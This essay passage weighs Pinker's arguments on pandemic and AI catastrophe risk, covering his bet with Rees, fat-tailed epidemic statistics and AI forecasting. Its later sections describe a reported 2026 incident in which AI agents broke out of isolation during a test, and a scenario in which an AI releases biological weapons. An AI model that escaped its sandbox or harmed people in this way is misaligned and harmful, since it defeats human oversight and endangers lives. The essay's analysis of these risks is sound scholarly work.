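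In a simple model, everyone is susceptible, a patient infects others at a rate *b*, and patients die at a rate *d* and recover at a rate *r*, so each patient infects *b* / (*d* + *r*) people on average. If *b* and *r* stay the same, a strain that kills faster has a larger *d* and infects fewer people, so natural selection favours milder strains. But a deadlier strain may also multiply faster in the body and shed more virus, which raises *b*. Selection can then favour a germ of intermediate severity. The model does not rule out a germ deadly enough to cause a catastrophe in either case.

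COVID-19 avoided the trade-off because patients usually spread it well before they died. Xi He and colleagues estimated in *Nature Medicine* in 2020 that 44 percent of transmission happened before the infecting person had symptoms. Patients who died usually did so more than two weeks after falling ill, when most had long since stopped infecting others, so their deaths did little to limit the virus's spread. Henig notes that many infected people felt healthy enough to go to work and cough on their colleagues, which in her view made the disease harder to contain than influenza.

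COVID-19 fits Pinker's account in that it was less lethal than SARS and spread much further. SARS killed almost one in ten of its known patients, while COVID-19 killed well under one in fifty of those it infected. But a milder disease can cause far more deaths. A virus that infects three billion people and kills one in 200 of them will kill 15 million. The virus also became more severe before it became milder. The Delta variant, which took over in 2021, was more contagious than its predecessors and put a larger share of patients in hospital. Omicron, which replaced it, was more contagious still but less severe.

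A deliberate designer might combine virulence and transmissibility where nature had not, but Pinker wrote in 2018 that genetic engineers did not know how. In 2021 he and Rees recalled in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), that Dutch and American researchers had altered bird flu in 2011. They described it as surprisingly easy to make the virus both more virulent and more transmissible, despite the usual trade-off. Those experiments were seven years old when *Enlightenment Now* appeared. The joint article overstates them, though, because the ferrets that caught the Dutch team's altered virus through the air did not die of it. The experiments showed that scientists could make a dangerous virus spread between mammals, but not that they could keep it equally deadly.

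### The bet with Martin Rees

Rees first made his prediction in 2002 on Long Bets, a website where people stake money on public forecasts. He predicted that one case of bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. He expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would have the skill to cause a biological catastrophe, and he thought governments would enforce rules on biotechnology no better than they enforce drug laws. He said he fervently hoped to lose.

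Pinker accepted in 2017 for $400, with the winnings to go to charity. On the website he repeated his points about mental biases and about pessimists' reputation for seriousness. He also gave three arguments about the event itself:

1. An extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened before is unlikely to happen in any given period. The two successful bioterror attacks he knew of had killed five people between them, and an accidental leak from a Soviet anthrax programme had killed 66.
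2. Few people want senseless destruction, and only a fraction of those have the knowledge and discipline to build a superbug.
3. Complicated plots tend to go wrong.

The second and third arguments apply to terrorism but not to error. A laboratory accident can happen without anyone wanting destruction, and the tendency of things to go wrong makes one more likely. Only the first argument applies to both halves of the bet, and the deadliest event Pinker cited to support it was an accident.

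COVID-19 easily passed the bet's threshold of a million casualties. The detailed terms counted people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead, but the deaths alone were enough. Ridley gives about half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. Ferguson wrote that Rees had already won. But Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, and that Pinker would not have taken it otherwise. Rees therefore could not win on the death toll without proof that a person had released the virus, by accident or on purpose.

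In July 2020 Pinker told Eaton that he would not collect on the bet until he knew the virus had not escaped from a Wuhan laboratory, because he did not want to "capitalise on our ignorance". When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made him the winner, but he and Rees agreed at once to wait for clearer evidence. In their joint article that June, they doubted whether anyone would ever settle the question. They also called natural pandemics an ever-present and probably growing threat, because people live closer together and fly more.

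In 2022 Pinker and Rees agreed to settle their bet by the Metaculus question *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim*. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two agencies from a list of 11 had stated that COVID-19 more likely than not came from a laboratory. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 2 percent. Ridley, who believes that the virus did leak, went through the list in December 2024 and found that no agency had said so. Most had expressed no view, China's was never likely to, and Public Health England no longer existed. Under the rule, the absence of a statement counted in Pinker's favour, so he won.

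In *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator* that month, Pinker (2024) granted that his win did not resolve the scientific question. He explained that a bet needs a fixed test and a deadline, while a scientist should keep revising a belief as evidence comes in. He wrote that Ridley and the biologist Alina Chan had moved him towards a laboratory leak, and that Peter Miller had given him counter-arguments. Miller had defended an animal origin in a debate with $100,000 at stake, which the blogger Scott Alexander described in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*. Miller pointed out that the first five officially confirmed patients, and half of the next 40, had links to a single Wuhan market. Even so, Pinker told Ridley that he put the probability of a leak at 0.6, which means he won the bet while thinking it more likely than not that Rees's prediction had come true.

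COVID-19 weakens Pinker's argument whatever the virus's origin. If the virus came from animals, it caused the kind of pandemic he had listed among false predictions, though his doubts about man-made plagues would still stand. If it came from a laboratory, a catastrophic bioerror happened within three years of his betting against one, though this would not undermine his doubts about terrorists.

In December 2024, a panel of the US House of Representatives endorsed the lab-leak explanation after a two-year inquiry, but Fortune (2024) reported that scientists and governments had reached no consensus. The CIA also favored a leak in January 2025, with low confidence. In June 2025, WHO's scientific advisers said that most of the published evidence supported an animal origin, but that they could not rule out a leak without data that China had not shared. Scientists were still debating both explanations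 in early 2026.

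## What failed alarms can show about rare disasters and AI

Pinker listed seven diseases that fell short of forecasts. Suppose 1 in 20 alarms about a disease is real, meaning that a deadly pandemic follows. Each alarm then has a 95 percent chance of being false, so the chance of seven false alarms in a row is 0.95 to the seventh power, or about 70 percent. If 1 alarm in 5 is real, that chance is about 21 percent, and if half are real, it is below 1 percent. Seven failures are therefore strong evidence against the view that most alarms are real, but they hardly count against the view that a few are. A reader who first thought 1 in 20 and 1 in 5 equally likely should now favour 1 in 20 by about 10 to 3, and even a 1 in 20 chance of a deadly pandemic is a good reason to prepare.

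The calculation assumes that the alarms are independent and that nobody picked them because they failed. Pinker's list meets neither condition. Experts who warned about bird flu in 2005 and swine flu in 2009 relied on much the same understanding of influenza, so one mistake could explain both failures. More seriously, Pinker was collecting false predictions. A list of only failures will contain seven failures whatever the true rate is, so we cannot estimate that rate from it.

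Counting alarms also leaves out how much harm each outbreak did. If the central estimate for swine flu is right, SARS, bird flu, swine flu, Ebola and variant CJD together killed about 300,000 people, an average of 60,000 per outbreak. Adding COVID-19, with its 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, raises the average about 40-fold, to about 2.5 million. Anyone who had used the average to estimate the danger in 2018 would therefore have badly underestimated it.

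### The dispute over fat tails

In a fat-tailed distribution, a few extreme events account for most of the total harm. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) tested whether epidemic deaths follow this pattern. They collected estimates for 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19 as it stood in April 2020. The median toll was 76,000 deaths, but the mean was 4.9 million. Four of the 72 (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the Spanish flu and HIV/AIDS) account for about 82 percent of the deaths.

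In a fat-tailed distribution, the chance that a toll exceeds a large number *x* is proportional to *x* to the power −1/ξ, where a larger ξ means a fatter tail. Cirillo and Taleb fitted this curve to the epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people and estimated ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. At that value, for very large tolls, an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare.

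Any ξ above 1 implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because no disease can kill more people than are alive. The two researchers therefore adjusted the curve so that no toll could exceed the world population. They calculated that epidemics above the threshold should kill 20.1 million people on average, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. To allow for bad data, they repeated the estimate 10,000 times with each toll changed at random by up to 20 percent, and another 10,000 times with up to seven epidemics deleted, and ξ stayed above 1.

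Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, observes that an epidemic's toll can have a fat tail even when its growth rate does not. Suppose the toll after time *t* is *e* to the power *rt*, and the chance that the growth rate *r* exceeds some value *g* is *e* to the power −λ*g*. The toll exceeds *x* when *r* is greater than ln(*x*)/*t*, and the chance of that is *x* to the power −λ/*t*. This is a fat tail, and it gets fatter the longer the epidemic grows unchecked. Deaths from asthma and tornadoes, which Pinker used to show that people misjudge risk, do not multiply this way, so last year's count is a good guide to next year's.

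Pinker had responded to this kind of analysis two years earlier, in the newspaper version of his chapter. He wrote that data at the extreme end of such curves are scattered and "generally misbehave", which makes estimation impossible, and concluded that "all we know is that very bad things can happen".

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, gives Pinker some support. Corral showed that the same 72 epidemics fit a log-normal distribution well. In this distribution, the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve and the average toll is finite. A power law fit as well only for the 21 deadliest epidemics, and its exponent kept changing as Corral moved the cut-off.

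The choice of curve makes little difference to someone planning for a pandemic. With each paper's reported values, either curve gives about a 1.6 percent chance that an epidemic in this class kills more than 100 million people. The chance of more than a billion deaths is about 0.4 percent on Cirillo and Taleb's curve and 0.25 percent on Corral's. Both curves leave a substantial risk of such extreme tolls, although Pinker is right that nobody knows the exact shape of the tail. Medical progress is a better reason for doubting the figures, since the Black Death was a bacterial disease that doctors can now treat with antibiotics. But HIV/AIDS and COVID-19 killed millions despite modern medicine.

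Uncertainty about such risks generally favours caution. Suppose an adviser cannot tell whether the yearly chance of a catastrophic pandemic is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and gives each equal weight. The average is about 1 in 200, much closer to the higher figure than the lower one. Cirillo and Taleb recommend planning for extremes, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes for the highest seas. But the adviser needs some reason to take the higher figure seriously, such as the precedents and known mechanism that pandemics have. Otherwise, anyone could justify unlimited spending by inventing a catastrophe and assigning it a probability of 1 in 100.

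### What false alarms cost

Pinker's argument that alarms do harm does not depend on how accurate they are on average. His most serious example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the US government justified by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. Fear of one disaster can also make another more likely. Pinker says nuclear powers refuse to rule out striking first partly because they want to deter other supposed threats, such as bioterror.

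The invasion of Iraq shows the danger of acting drastically on an alarm without checking it. UN inspectors had reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Precautions against disease are usually cheaper and easier to reverse than a war, and some, such as vaccine research, are useful even if the expected outbreak never comes. If 1 alarm in 20 is real, a precaution taken at every alarm is worth taking if it saves more than 20 times its cost when the alarm is real. Only some precautions would pass that test, so it makes more sense to judge each response separately than to discount all alarms.

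Pinker points out that people can worry about only so much. That is a fair argument against long lists of exotic dangers, but it doesn't justify neglecting pandemics.

Pinker's evidence of fatalism is a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought their way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". But the survey does not establish that warnings made them think so, since people who are already gloomy may be more inclined to agree with both statements. Pinker called the warnings a "drumbeat of doom", a phrase that Phil Torres, a writer on human extinction, criticized as misleading in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*. Torres also wrote that scholars of these risks already treat them as problems to solve, as Pinker recommends.

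Some of those scholars do despair. *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) takes its title from a political scientist's answer when asked how he was doing. But warnings can also spur people to act, as the Ebola projections probably did.

### Events that have never happened

When he bet against Rees, Pinker argued that the odds are against any extreme and specific event that has never happened before. This argument is sensible when the period is short. People have imagined many novel disasters, including particle colliders that destroy the Earth, and very few have occurred.

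A clean record is less reassuring about longer periods. If a disaster has a 6 percent chance of happening each year, there is about a 5 percent chance of going 50 years without one. Fifty years without a disaster therefore do not quite rule out a yearly risk of 6 percent, and at that rate the chance of a disaster in the next 20 years is 71 percent.

Whether a forecast passes Pinker's test also depends on how narrowly one describes the event. Before 2019, no known coronavirus had killed millions of people, so a forecast of COVID-19 would have failed, while a forecast of another pandemic would have passed easily.

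Past years are a poor guide when conditions change. In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagined a book published in 1923 about how much the lives of Europe's Jews had improved since their emancipation. Its author could have argued that an absurd number of things would have to go wrong at once to undo that progress. The example shows how reasonable such an argument can sound shortly before it fails, though it does not show that any particular catastrophe is likely.

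### From pandemics to AI

Since 1918 there have been four influenza pandemics, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19, or about one every 17 years. This record provides a base rate for pandemics, but there is none for an AI takeover, which has never happened. The years without a takeover are weak evidence about the future, because AI systems were less capable then than they are now. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would survive to record that the alarm had been true, so any list of past alarms about such disasters can contain only false ones.

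The bias of forecasters might carry over from disease to AI. If people exaggerate pandemics because fear attracts attention and money, they may exaggerate the danger of AI for the same reasons. Some critics suspect AI companies of talking about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are, or to win regulation that keeps out competitors.

Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 percent or more. That is good evidence against a corporate plot. But vivid stories can also sway academics, and their answers are the kind of subjective estimates that Pinker distrusts. Nobody has measured how much experts on pandemics or AI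 exaggerate, so a reader cannot take a discount from one field and apply it to the other.

"AI 2027" is a scenario that Alexander helped to write and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in 2030, lets them spread silently, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Some of Pinker's reasons for doubting bioterrorism do not apply here. Few people want to commit mass murder, but the AI does not need help from anyone who does, and it cannot catch the disease it releases. His point that such a germ is hard to engineer still applies, because nobody has made anything like the weapon in the scenario.

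### Which way AI forecasts have erred

In the largest test so far, forecasters underestimated AI progress, which is the opposite of what we would expect if technology forecasters tend to exaggerate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews this test, a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). By the time of the review, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

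AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across that question and three other tests of AI ability, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in earlier forecasting contests, which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. The contests covered tests such as MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. The experts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters remained too cautious.

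These results are evidence against the idea that predictions about technology are always inflated. But they do not show that warnings of catastrophe are too mild, because someone can underestimate how quickly AI improves and still overestimate how much harm it will do. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

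Two other findings fit Pinker's outlook better. The participants expected far more progress in green technology than occurred, so they could overestimate a technology they had hopes for. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

The most alarmed forecasters have also overshot. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own "AI 2027" scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of during 2027. Predicting an event a year or two too early is a much smaller error than predicting one that never comes.

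### Pinker's case against AI takeover in late 2026

Torres thought Pinker had misrepresented the people who worry about AI. Torres argued that when the philosopher Nick Bostrom called doom the "default outcome" of superintelligence, Bostrom was describing what would happen if nobody solved the problem of controlling it. Bostrom's warning was therefore a scenario, like the CDC's Ebola projection, rather than a forecast.

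Pinker answered a related attack by Torres in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He complained that people who spread fear of AI imagine a technology without obvious safeguards and then say it needs them. He wrote that nobody would build a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, and that even his food processor has a safety guard. But designers fit guards because someone has noticed the danger, so safeguards are a reason to expect a solution only if people take the warnings seriously enough to build them.

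Aaronson considered other threats more urgent than AI, but he found Pinker's reasons for dismissing the AI threat weak. Pinker held that intelligence is a set of separate tools with no built-in desire for power, and that a truly intelligent system would understand what people meant. Aaronson replied that if intelligence and motives are separate, a very capable system could pursue goals that seem insane to us, as clever people sometimes do.

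He compared the argument that an AI would depend on physical resources and human help to what a mammoth could have said about the first humans, who were smaller and weaker. He also doubted that engineers would refuse to build something dangerous, since they had built nuclear weapons for what seemed good reasons. He added that an AI would be harder to contain than a bomb because people can copy software.

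The argument resumed in 2022 over whether larger language models would overcome the mistakes of GPT-3, an early text generator. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, GPT-3's blunders impressed Pinker more than its abilities did, while Aaronson had the opposite reaction. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, recalls that Pinker doubted in 2022 that later models would avoid such failures, and said of AI in 2023, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Pinker's doubts about AI progress have since proved wrong. Later models soon mastered the simple sums that GPT-3 got wrong, and by October 2026, as Alexander notes, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

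Two of his factual claims from 2018 have also held up poorly. He wrote that he knew of no project to build artificial general intelligence, but OpenAI committed itself to that goal in a charter published two months after his book. He also wrote that no AI program had made a move against its makers. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a July cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to be isolated.

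The break-in was not an attempt to rule humanity, so it is consistent with Pinker's view that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. It is harder to reconcile with his confidence that engineers would test a powerful system before trusting it, because the agents escaped during a test. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, interviewed a sceptic who thinks the predictions of doom are mistaken despite the year's incidents with rogue agents.

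Pinker's emphasis has shifted. In September 2026 he turned down Alexander's challenge to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, accepted that AI has real dangers but called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", starting with the machine that turns people into paperclips. Two months later, Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguished AI safety from AI doom and criticized "AI 2027". This is a stronger argument, because each detail added to a story makes it less likely to happen exactly as told, and the ending of "AI 2027" is very detailed. But the broader claim that AI could cause a catastrophe does not depend on that ending, just as the case for preparing for a pandemic never depended on bird flu.

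Pinker's argument that an AI can learn about the world only through observation and experiment also still has force. An AI would have to test a new germ or a new factory, and those tests would take time and give people a chance to notice what it is doing, though they might not stop it. His claim that intelligence is not a single quantity matters less than it did. Alexander points out that the models that translate best also tend to be best at writing sonnets and predicting political events, so general improvement is possible even if intelligence has many parts.

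Pinker's objection to precise odds of extinction has changed less since 2018 than his other objections. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", a phrase quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical verdict on the quarrel. He is right that nobody can derive these numbers from past cases, but the same reasoning applies to a number close to zero. Robbins also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it, and that neither wants to ban it.
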